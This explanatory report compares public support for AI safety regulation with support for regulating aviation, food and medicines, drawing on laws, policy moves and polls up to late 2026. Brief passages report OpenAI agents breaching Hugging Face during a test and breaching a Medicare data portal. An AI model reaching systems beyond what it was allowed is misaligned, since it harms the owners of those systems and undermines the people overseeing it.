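# Public acceptance of government safety regulation for AI compared with aviation, food and medicines

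## How planes, food, medicines and AI are regulated for safety, and what public acceptance means

Safety regulation means binding rules that the state sets and enforces to keep a product or service from harming people. Aviation, food and medicines have been under such rules for generations, and disasters prompted many of them. Few people think much about these rules when they board a plane or open a tin of soup. For artificial intelligence (AI), by contrast, the European Union has a general statute that takes effect in stages, California has several narrower laws, and the US federal and UK governments rely mostly on voluntary arrangements with companies.

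Whether the public would accept for AI the kind of oversight it already lives with in aviation, food and medicines is several questions, because those three industries are regulated in quite different ways. Surveys can also measure "acceptance" in at least four ways, which may give different results.

### Aircraft, medicines and food

Aviation safety regulation is based on certification, in which a regulator finds that a design or an operator meets set standards. A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which rules apply to the design. The manufacturer then uses analysis, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design meets each rule. The FAA checks the evidence, though it delegates much of the checking to authorised engineers on the manufacturer's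 staff. Airlines are certified separately. An airline submits its manuals, training programmes and maintenance arrangements, demonstrates them to inspectors, and receives an operating certificate that the FAA can later suspend. If a fault is found after an aircraft type enters service, the FAA can order every operator of that type to inspect or repair their aircraft by a deadline. In the EU, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies designs and national authorities certify most airlines. In the UK, the Civil Aviation Authority does both.

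New medicines need pre-market approval, meaning a regulator must judge them safe and effective before anyone may sell them. In the United States, a company tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals, then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it in people. Trials usually run in three phases, growing from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. FDA reviewers use the results to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. Post-market monitoring continues after approval. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and the regulator can add warnings, require more studies or take the drug off the market. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency does the same work. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency evaluates most new kinds of drug and the European Commission grants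 the authorisation.

Companies, by contrast, can sell most new food products without a regulator's approval, provided the ingredients are lawful and the factory follows hygiene rules. Exceptions include new additives and, in the EU and UK, "novel foods" with no history of use there. Producers write their own plans for controlling hazards, and inspectors visit to check that the plans are sound and are being followed. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture inspects meat, poultry and processed eggs, with inspectors on site at slaughterhouses, while the FDA covers most other food through visits that may be years apart. When something goes wrong, the company normally recalls the product itself, and the FDA can order a recall if it refuses. The Food Standards Agency oversees the system in England, Wales and Northern Ireland (Scotland has its own body), and local councils do much of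 the inspecting. In the EU, national authorities inspect, while the European Food Safety Authority advises on risk.

Regulating AI "like medicines" would therefore mean keeping a product off the market until a regulator approved it, while regulating it "like food" would mean allowing most products to be sold without prior approval and inspecting afterwards. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should face the same rules as other industries could mean either.

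### Binding AI rules in December 2026

The EU has gone furthest in regulating AI. Its AI Act bans some practices, such as social scoring and manipulative techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Those bans have applied since February 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Makers of the largest models have further duties on systemic risk. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU's AI Office can now carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues.

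The part of the Act that most resembles product safety law does not yet apply. It covers "high-risk" AI, including stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. An amending regulation, whose agreed text the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June, postponed the start dates to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products. According to the recitals, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, whereas a new drug needs a regulator's approval before it can be sold.

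The United States has no comparable federal statute. General laws cover some AI products, and the FDA authorises medical devices that contain AI, but as of September no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). Many bills have been proposed. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

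That bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The bill might not have covered the breach, because it applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model. Congress still had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain when the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) surveyed the proposals on December 4.

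California has filled some of the gap. A 2025 law, SB 53, requires certain developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws in September 2026, which regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 auditors must register before they audit AI for compliance with state law, but developers don't have to commission audits. Developers have a legal incentive to do so, because a court may take an audit into account if someone sues over harm from a model. Newsom has since asked experts whether the state should also place independent verifiers inside AI laboratories.

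Britain has no general AI statute either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the law, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous system. The government's AI Security Institute sees major American models before release, but has no statutory right to do so. In October ministers tabled a clause for a cyber security bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers intend to wait before introducing dedicated legislation and to seek common international standards first, through Britain's G20 presidency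 in 2027.

Australia's government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024 but dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025, preferring to rely on existing privacy, consumer and sector-specific laws. The outlet Information Age reported in November 2026 that the government was planning a tougher approach, after an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

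### The "FDA for AI" and the September accord

Proposals to regulate AI like medicines date from 2017, according to the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. One early example it cites, Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms*, compared opaque algorithms to complex drugs whose effects are hard to foresee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale, with the power to revoke those licences. The institute says the approach appeals because companies would have to vet their systems before releasing them to the public. It also warns that certification could become a box-ticking exercise and that the industry could capture its regulator. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson rejected the whole approach, arguing that it would lead to technological stagnation.

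In May 2026 the White House briefly seemed to be considering government review of new AI models. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that officials were discussing it, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the plan to the FDA. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance used the same comparison to oppose it, arguing in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) that fearful regulators delay useful products to protect themselves. He wrote that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, down from 50 the year before, although the number of drugs in testing had risen from about 11,000 to more than 14,000. Those figures are weak evidence of excessive caution, since they would look the same if more of the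 candidates were poor. The administration's draft also did not contain the power he objected to.

The draft order would have let companies voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, writes that the order would have assigned the testing to the National Security Agency, which works in secret, whereas the FDA is a civilian body whose rules go through public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court. President Donald Trump called off the signing at the last moment anyway, saying the order "could have been a blocker."

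*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that Trump signed a similar order on June 2, with the window cut from 90 days to 30. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), describes a "voluntary framework" in section 3(b). Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A month later, the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan repeated that there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

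Then, on September 29, Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed what they called an accord. The companies agreed to run "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to set up board committees to read the auditors' reports (WBOI, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed. Accounts differ on who signed for OpenAI. The copy that Trump posted carried the name of its president, Greg Brockman, while a later Associated Press report named Altman. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary, in remarks reported the same day (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Trump called the document "morally binding". It has no legal weight (Eastland,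 *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*), though its text leaves open the possibility that Congress might one day turn the steps into law.

Of the older models, the accord looks most like aviation regulation without the FAA. There are standards and inspectors, but the company picks its inspector, and no public authority can order a product out of use. Americans who answer surveys about AI regulation in late 2026 are therefore mostly judging rules that do not exist yet.

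### Four measures of acceptance

Acceptance here means willingness to live under safety rules. Surveys measure it by asking people whether they support having the rules, whether they want more of them, whether they would bear the costs, and whether they have confidence in the regulator.

| Measure | What the pollster asks | Dana on medicines | Dana on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for rules | Should the government set binding safety rules? | Yes | Yes |
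| Demand for more rules | Should there be more regulation than now? | No, it is about right | Yes, much more |
| Readiness to bear costs | Would you wait an extra year for a new product so that a regulator could test it? | Yes | No |
| Confidence in the regulator | Would you trust a federal agency to do this well? | Mostly | Hardly at all |

Dana's answers don't contradict each other, but a pollster who asked her only one question would draw different conclusions depending on which it was. Her answer to the second would suggest that she is keener on regulating AI than medicines, her answer to the third or fourth would suggest the reverse, and her answer to the first would show no difference.

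The second measure, demand for more rules, is the easiest to misread because it is roughly the level of regulation a person wants minus the level they believe already exists. Suppose Dana wants medicines regulated at 8 on a ten-point scale and thinks they are already there, so her demand for more is zero. She wants AI at 5 and thinks it is at 1, so her demand is 4. She wants far more new regulation for AI than for medicines, even though she wants AI regulated less strictly. Someone who fully accepts a strict system can therefore score lower than someone who would settle for a fairly loose one. The score also depends on beliefs that may be wrong, since many people have little idea what the law currently requires of a food factory, let alone an AI company.

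The other measures also have limits. People can express support without giving anything up. A survey measures their readiness to accept drawbacks, such as delays or higher prices, only if its question mentions them, and people may behave differently when they actually face them. When Dana rates her confidence in the FDA, she is judging a known institution. No American agency licenses AI models, so her confidence in an AI regulator is a guess about a body that does not exist, probably influenced by her view of government in general.

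### What a poll can show

The way a pollster finds respondents limits what a poll can establish. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as addresses or telephone numbers. Each person then has a known chance of selection, which lets the pollster estimate sampling error. For a share near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size, or 2.8 percentage points for 1,202 people. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported a margin of 3.5 points for a Quinnipiac University poll of that size in September 2026. Published margins are often larger than the simple formula gives because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which reduces precision. These margins don't account for bad question wording or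 for the many people who don't answer the phone.

An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take surveys, often online and for small payments. Pollsters weight these samples too, by traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. This is a concern for polls about AI because people who take online surveys may be more comfortable with the technology than others of the same age and education. Opt-in samples are more reliable in experiments, where researchers show different wordings to randomly chosen halves of the same panel. The difference between the two halves' answers can be informative even when neither half is representative of the country.

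Sponsors influence poll results mainly through the questions they ask. A group that campaigns for AI regulation can ask whether companies should test their models for dangerous abilities, without mentioning what the tests would cost. A trade association can ask about red tape that would help China. Both will probably get the majority they hoped for, even if they poll the same public in the same week. Such a poll can still be useful if the sponsor publishes the full questionnaire and every result.

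## Polls that rate AI and other industries on the same question

Most polls about AI regulation ask only about AI, so they can't show whether people want more rules for AI in particular or for big companies generally. YouGov, an online polling company, has asked Americans about AI alongside dozens of other industries four times since 2023. In the latest poll, far more people wanted extra regulation for AI than for medicines, airlines or food. But the share who either wanted extra regulation or were content with today's rules was almost the same for all four industries.

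### The YouGov series

YouGov asks whether each industry should be much more, somewhat more, somewhat less or much less regulated, or have no change in regulation. Respondents can also say they are not sure. The first survey, *Regulation of Industries* (2023), covered 44 industries and was completed by 2,000 adult citizens in February 2023. YouGov repeated the survey with 2,267 people for *Regulation of Industries* (2024), 1,108 for *Industry regulation* (2025), and 1,116 in March 2026. Each person saw a random selection of roughly half the industries, so the industries shown alongside AI varied. YouGov recruited respondents from its opt-in panel and weighted them to match the adult citizen population.

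Share of US adult citizens who want each industry "much more" or "somewhat more" regulated:

| Industry | February 2023 | September 2024 | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 57% | 72% | 71% | 79% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 64% | 66% | 69% | 65% |
| Airlines | 52% | 55% | 56% | 52% |
| Food and beverage | 39% | 45% | 55% | 51% |

In 2023, support for more regulation was highest for pharmaceuticals, and AI was level with social media. Most of AI's rise came in the next 19 months, when support for more regulation of it grew by 15 points. The next largest increase, for grocery, was 8 points, and YouGov (2024) described AI as the one exception among opinions that had otherwise barely changed. The share wanting "much more" regulation of AI rose from 33% to 49% over those 19 months and was 50% in August 2025, compared with 38% for pharmaceuticals.

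The rise was largely specific to AI. YouGov lists "technology" as a separate industry, and the share wanting more regulation of it was 49% in 2023, 60% in August 2025 and 53% in March 2026.

Some of the demand for more AI regulation would probably exist for any industry, so the AI figure is best compared with the figures for other industries. For every industry in the first three waves, more people wanted regulation increased than wanted it reduced. YouGov found the smallest gap for cannabis, at 39% to 34% in 2023. Even for the fashion industry, 20% wanted more regulation in August 2025 and 14% wanted less.

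The question also uses the word "regulated" without mentioning safety. Someone who wants airlines more regulated may be thinking of cancelled flights and baggage fees, and someone who wants drug companies more regulated may be thinking of prices. In a November 2024 YouGov poll on health priorities, 71% called prescription drug costs a very important issue for the government (*What Americans think of RFK Jr.'s Make America Healthy Again agenda*, 2024). People who want AI more regulated may be thinking of jobs, copyright or fake videos. The series therefore measures demand for regulation of all kinds, and how much of that demand is for safety regulation is unknown.

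### Which gaps are larger than the sampling error

YouGov publishes one margin of error for each whole survey, but only 683 of the 1,116 people in the March 2026 wave rated AI. About as many rated pharmaceuticals (665), airlines (663) and food and beverage (653). The margin of error is larger for these smaller groups, and weighting increases it further.

The effect of weighting can be estimated. In August 2025 YouGov's weights had a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.996. A standard approximation multiplies the variance of an estimate by one plus the square of that standard deviation, which here is about 2. The margin of error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of about 1.41. Applied to a sample of 1,108, that turns a simple margin of 2.9 points into 4.2, which is what YouGov published. The March 2026 survey was almost the same size and had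 a similar overall margin, so the same factor should serve. For the 79% who wanted more regulation of AI, the 95% margin is then

1.96 × 1.41 × √(0.79 × 0.21 ÷ 683) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 points either way. The margins for the other three industries are between 5 and 5.5 points.

The margin of error for the difference between two industries is about 7 points here, larger than the margin for either industry alone because both figures can be wrong. AI's leads over pharmaceuticals (14 points), airlines (27) and food and beverage (28) are all well beyond that, as are the leads of pharmaceuticals over airlines and food. Airlines and food are effectively tied, at one point apart.

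AI's 22-point rise since 2023 is far too large to be sampling error, and food's 12-point rise is also too large. The changes for pharmaceuticals and airlines could be sampling error. AI's latest increase, from 71% to 79%, only just exceeds its margin of about 7 points, so another wave could easily reverse some of it. AI has been ahead of airlines and food in all four waves. Its lead over pharmaceuticals is newer and less certain, and in August 2025 it was 2 points, effectively a tie.

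These calculations don't account for any bias from YouGov's opt-in panel, such as members being unusually comfortable with AI. If members were unusually supportive of regulation in general, that would distort the comparison less, because it would raise support for regulating all four industries.

### Desired change and desired level

YouGov's question measures whether people want more regulation than they think exists now, not how much regulation they want overall.

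These industries start from very different levels of regulation, so a poll that asks whether each should be more regulated can show a gap between them even when people want the same level for all. Suppose 100 people want every industry regulated at 7 on a ten-point scale. All of them believe AI is at 2, so all 100 say AI should be more regulated. Half believe airlines are already at 7 and half believe they are at 5, so 50 say airlines should be more regulated. The poll would show a gap of 50 percentage points between AI and airlines.

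The actual gap may well have arisen partly in this way, since medicines and airlines are already under strict rules and AI mostly isn't. People who are satisfied with a strict system answer "no change", and that answer counts against the industry in a ranking of demand for more rules. Adding it back gives the share of people who want at least as much regulation as there is now:

| Industry, March 2026 | More regulated | No change | At least today's rules |
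|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 79% | 8% | 87% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 65% | 19% | 84% |
| Airlines | 52% | 30% | 82% |
| Food and beverage | 51% | 32% | 83% |

The 28-point spread in the first column shrinks to 5 points in the last. With samples of this size, any of AI's remaining leads could be due to chance. AI did not lead in August 2025, when the same total was 83% for both pharmaceuticals and food, 79% for AI and 76% for airlines. Many of the people missing from those totals had no opinion. Among people who gave one that month, between 91% and 93% wanted at least today's rules for each of the four industries.

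Very few Americans want less regulation of any of these industries, which is decent evidence that they don't resist government rules for AI more than rules for aeroplanes or medicines.

These answers are not evidence that people would accept equally strict rules for AI, because "today's rules" differ by industry. Answering "no change" on pharmaceuticals means supporting years of trials and a regulator that can block a drug, while the same answer on AI means supporting a few state laws and some promises from companies. Even people who want AI "much more regulated" could have in mind much weaker rules than drug companies already face. To find out how strict people want the rules to be, a pollster has to describe a fixed standard, and some surveys do this by naming the standard used in another industry.

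Changes over time are ambiguous for the same reason. People can move from "no change" to "more" because they now want stricter rules, or because they have learned that the existing rules are weaker than they thought. For example, someone who assumed in 2023 that the government tested chatbots before release, and later learned that it didn't, would switch to "more" even though their standards had stayed the same.

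In March 2026, the 13% of respondents outside the 87% for AI either wanted less regulation or were unsure. In 2023 these two groups made up 26%, with 10% wanting less regulation and 16% unsure. The unsure share was 14% in both September 2024 and August 2025, and at most about 13% in March 2026. The published figures therefore show a drop in undecided answers, but it may be small, and it accounts for only part of AI's rise. The share choosing "no change" on AI also halved, from 16% to 8%, and all of that fall came before September 2024.

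By August 2025, respondents were no more likely to be unsure about AI (14%) than about airlines (16%). Women were twice as likely as men to be unsure about AI (18% to 9%), which is why fewer women than men asked for more regulation in that wave. These figures don't measure whether people knew what the rules were.

Existing regulation also varies between countries, and YouGov's series covers only US citizens. People in France or Germany who were asked the same question would be judging whether AI needs more regulation than the EU's AI Act already provides. If a lower share of Europeans asked for "more", the percentages alone would not show whether they care less about regulating AI or think their governments have already done some of it.

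### Party differences

Support for more AI regulation differed little by party in early 2023. Democrats were 6 points more likely than Republicans to want it, which is within the margin of error for groups of that size, and Republicans were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose "much more". By September 2024 there was a real gap, with Democrats 15 points more likely to want more regulation. The gap was 9 points in August 2025, but only about 150 people from each party rated AI in that wave, too few to establish that the gap had narrowed.

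Share wanting more regulation, by party, in selected waves:

| Industry and date | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, February 2023 | 63% | 53% | 57% |
| AI, September 2024 | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| AI, August 2025 | 76% | 72% | 67% |
| Pharmaceuticals, September 2024 | 80% | 62% | 53% |
| Pharmaceuticals, August 2025 | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| Airlines, February 2023 | 64% | 46% | 45% |
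| Airlines, March 2026 | 58% | 49% | 50% |
| Food and beverage, March 2026 | 61% | 46% | 46% |

In all three waves, a majority of every group wanted more regulation of AI. Opinion on firearms and on oil and gas, by contrast, was split by party. In August 2025, 87% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted more regulation of firearms, and 70% and 31% respectively wanted more regulation of oil and gas. That month, 72% of Trump voters and 87% of Kamala Harris voters wanted more regulation of AI.

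Pharmaceuticals look like the most stable of the four industries, with a national total between 64% and 69% in all four waves. But between September 2024 and August 2025, support for more regulation fell by 16 points among Democrats and rose by 14 among Republicans. Democratic support had been 27 points higher than Republican support, and by August 2025 the two were roughly equal. These changes largely cancelled out in the national total.

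The 2024 election took place between the polls, and Trump then chose Robert F. Kennedy Jr. to run the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA. Kennedy had campaigned against food additives, pesticides and the drug industry under the slogan "Make America Healthy Again". Two weeks after the vote, YouGov surveyed 1,064 people about this agenda and repeated its regulation question for eight industries related to health and food. Since September, the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation had risen by at least 20 points for health insurance, health care, food and beverage, and agriculture. Among all adults, support for more regulation rose from 45% to 57% for food and beverage, and from 66% to 74% for pharmaceuticals.

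Food factories and hospitals did not come under a new set of rules in those two months, but there had been a change in who would write the rules and in what Kennedy was saying about the industries. His net favourability among Republicans was +63 by then, up from +19 in April 2023. The survey may also have raised support for regulation a little, since it was mostly about Kennedy and health, and people who have just been thinking about food additives are probably more willing to regulate food.

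Some of the increase lasted. Between September 2024 and August 2025, the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation rose from 36% to 54% for health care and from 39% to 50% for health insurance. But among all adults, support for more regulation of agriculture rose from 35% before the election to 44% just after it, then fell to 36% by the following August. National support for more regulation of food and beverage has gradually fallen to 51%, and by March 2026 Democrats were again much more likely than Republicans to support it.

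Public opinion about regulating the older industries also shifts, so it is not a fixed baseline for AI. Food has had state inspectors for generations, yet the share of Americans who wanted more food regulation changed by 12 percentage points in about ten weeks. Opinion about AI regulation could presumably change as quickly if a party leader championed it or turned against it.

### Gallup's question about business in general

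Gallup has a much older question, whether the government regulates business and industry too much, too little or about the right amount, and its results seem at first to contradict YouGov's. The most common answer is usually "too much". Gallup's *In U.S., Half Still Say Gov't Regulates Business Too Much* put that answer at 49% in 2015, with 21% saying "too little" and 27% "about right". In 2023 the shares were 44%, 25% and 31%, close to the averages since 2001. Gallup asked the question 15 times between 1993 and 2012, and the "too little" share never exceeded a third.

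A quarter of Americans think business has too little regulation, but more than half want more regulation of AI, drug companies and airlines. The difference depends partly on how the answers are grouped. Gallup and YouGov both ask people to compare the regulation they want with what they think exists, so people who answer "about right" can be added to those who answer "too little" in both polls. In 2024, 55% of Gallup's respondents gave one of those two answers and 42% said "too much", so most Americans did not want a general reduction. According to Gallup, the "too much" share has never passed 50%.

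Even so, 55% is far below the roughly 80% who wanted at least today's rules for each of YouGov's four industries. The phrase "government regulation of business and industry" may make people think of a small shop's paperwork as readily as a jet engine or a cancer drug, and Gallup notes that Americans are more sympathetic to small businesses than to big ones. Answers also change when the question mentions a purpose for regulation. In a Pew Research survey that Gallup cites, almost six in ten agreed that regulation of business is necessary to protect the public interest, while 40% said it usually does more harm than good.

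The contrast is sharpest among Republicans. In September 2024, 69% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents told Gallup that there was too much regulation of business, and 10% said there was too little. In the same month, 65% of Republicans told YouGov that AI should be more regulated. If the two samples represent roughly the same people, at least a third of Republicans must have held both opinions, because the two shares add up to 134%. A person can think the government interferes too much with business as a whole and still want more regulation of one part of it.

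Answers to Gallup's general question about regulation also change with the president's party. The share of Republicans who saw too much regulation rose under Barack Obama, to a record 84% in 2011, then fell in Trump's first term and rose again under Joe Biden. Democrats' answers have been steadier. In 2024, 13% of them said there was too much regulation and 44% said there was too little. Views of government power change even more. Gallup's *Record-High 62% Say U.S. Government Has Too Much Power* (2025) reports that the share of Democrats who think the federal government is too powerful rose from 25% to 66% in the first year of Trump's second term, while the share of Republicans fell from 75% to 58%. Yet 76% of Democrats wanted more AI regulation in August 2025, so many of them wanted new rules from a government they already considered too powerful.

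The difference between AI and business in general does not seem to come mainly from question wording, although YouGov's first answer option is "much more regulated" and Gallup's is "too much". In a survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted between February and March 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, 65% said that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In recent years, between 23% and 27% have given Gallup the same answer about business as a whole. The two questions are not identical and come from different years, but wording is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points.

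## Surveys that ask whether AI should meet the standards of planes or medicines

Some pollsters, instead of using YouGov's open-ended phrase "more regulated", ask about an existing standard, such as the safety of airliners or the approval of medicines. In their surveys, between 55% and 94% of respondents wanted AI to meet the standard. The questions differ too much to rank aviation against medicines using these figures.

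### The Australian survey

The highest figure comes from the University of Queensland's Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), in which 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, 2026, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*).

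The article does not print the question or its answer options, and "expect" could mean either that respondents predict AI will be as safe as flying or that they insist it should be. Noetel, a psychologist at the university, reads the answers as a demand. He is probably right, because only 23% of the respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. But people can easily make that demand when a question mentions no drawbacks. Hardly anyone would say that AI should be more dangerous than an aeroplane, and most people don't know how dangerous an aeroplane is, so respondents may have taken "aviation" to mean simply "very safe".

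In the same survey, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much, though respondents could not answer that they expected it to get the balance right. Seventy-two percent put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and 83% thought regulation already lagged behind the technology. About nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust.

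SARA also found that 80% of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority supported delays of even 50 years. A 40-year-old who agrees to wait 50 years gives up nearly everything they might personally gain from the technology.

But the delay question states the risk, so even someone who thinks it is close to zero has to answer as if it were 5% and as if waiting were certain to remove nine-tenths of it. If "catastrophe" meant the death of everyone alive, the delay would save about 370 million lives on average (4.5% of 8.2 billion). Most people who accept those numbers will accept the delay, so the 80% is better evidence of how Australians weigh lives against time than of how dangerous they think AI is.

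In response to another question, half the respondents said they would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The other half presumably would accept it or were unsure. If both questions went to the whole sample, at least 44% of respondents (94 plus 50, minus 100) wanted aviation-level safety but did not refuse a gamble that no aviation regulator would permit. Many people who endorse the aviation standard may therefore be willing to relax it for a large enough benefit.

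### The claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier than flying

Noetel compares the 94% with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times using AI experts' estimates. The article gives the inputs but doesn't show the calculation, though a reader can reconstruct most of it.

The article puts the risk of dying at 1 in 30 million per flight, and deaths at about 150 a year. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, or roughly 1,640 a day. This matches the article's opening image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, if each carries about 330 people.

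The forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Over 75 years, 600,000 deaths a year add up to 45 million. For a 2% chance to produce an average of 45 million deaths, the catastrophe would have to kill 45 million ÷ 0.02 = 2.25 billion people, more than a quarter of humanity. The higher multiple gives a similar toll, 2.8 billion, if it comes from the 12% forecast. The researchers may have assumed something of that size, and the result depends heavily on it:

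| Deaths in the catastrophe | Average deaths a year, given a 2% chance by 2100 | Multiple of aviation deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2,700 | 18 |
| 820 million (a tenth of humanity) | 219,000 | 1,500 |
| 2.25 billion | 600,000 | 4,000 |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 2.2 million | 15,000 |

A bigger problem is that the aviation figure counts actual deaths, while the AI figure is a judgement about something that has never happened. Noetel points out that the forecasters have proven records in prediction tournaments, but nobody can yet have a record of predicting events in 2100.

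In a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took an "existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

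Newer estimates are no easier to compare with air crashes. In a study described by UQ News (2026), experts judged 5 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, even if governments and companies adopted pragmatic safeguards over the next five years. Neil Thompson, director of the research group MIT FutureTech, said people would consider risks that high intolerable in aviation or nuclear power. But the harms in that study included financial losses and authoritarian takeover, and there is no obvious way to express those as a multiple of 150 deaths.

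The comparison also depends on the unit. The risk of flying comes with each flight, whereas the forecasts cover most of a century and include people who never use AI. Someone who takes ten flights a year for 75 years has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of dying in a crash. Under the assumptions behind the 4,000 figure, the same person has about a 1 in 180 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, which is about 220 times the risk from flying.

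Noetel's broader point holds despite most of these objections. If the 2% forecast were 20 times too high, the same method would still give an estimate that AI is 200 times as deadly as aviation. But the figure of 4,000 is a rough illustration, and anyone who rejects long-range forecasts of catastrophe altogether has no reason to accept the comparison.

### One failure in a billion flight-hours

Engineers who design airliners must show that any fault that would probably destroy the aircraft has an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this limit from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults of this kind and divided that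 rate equally among them. An airliner that flies 90,000 hours in its working life therefore has at most about a 1 in 11,000 chance of suffering any particular fault of this kind.

This number excludes pilot error, weather and other causes, so it is not a passenger's risk of dying. It is also hard to apply to AI. If a billion people each used a chatbot for an hour a week, a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of use would allow about one catastrophe every week. The limit works for aircraft partly because a crash destroys only one aeroplane and whatever it hits, while some forecasts for AI involve harm to whole populations.

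When regulating medical devices, the FDA considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients are exposed, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For example, if a million patients each use a device once, it malfunctions once in 10,000 uses, and one malfunction in 100 causes harm, then about one patient will be harmed.

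*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and calls for public deliberation on them. Aviation regulators could start from decades of accident records, but there is no such record for AI in emergency response or urgent medical triage, and no agreement about how often these systems may fail.

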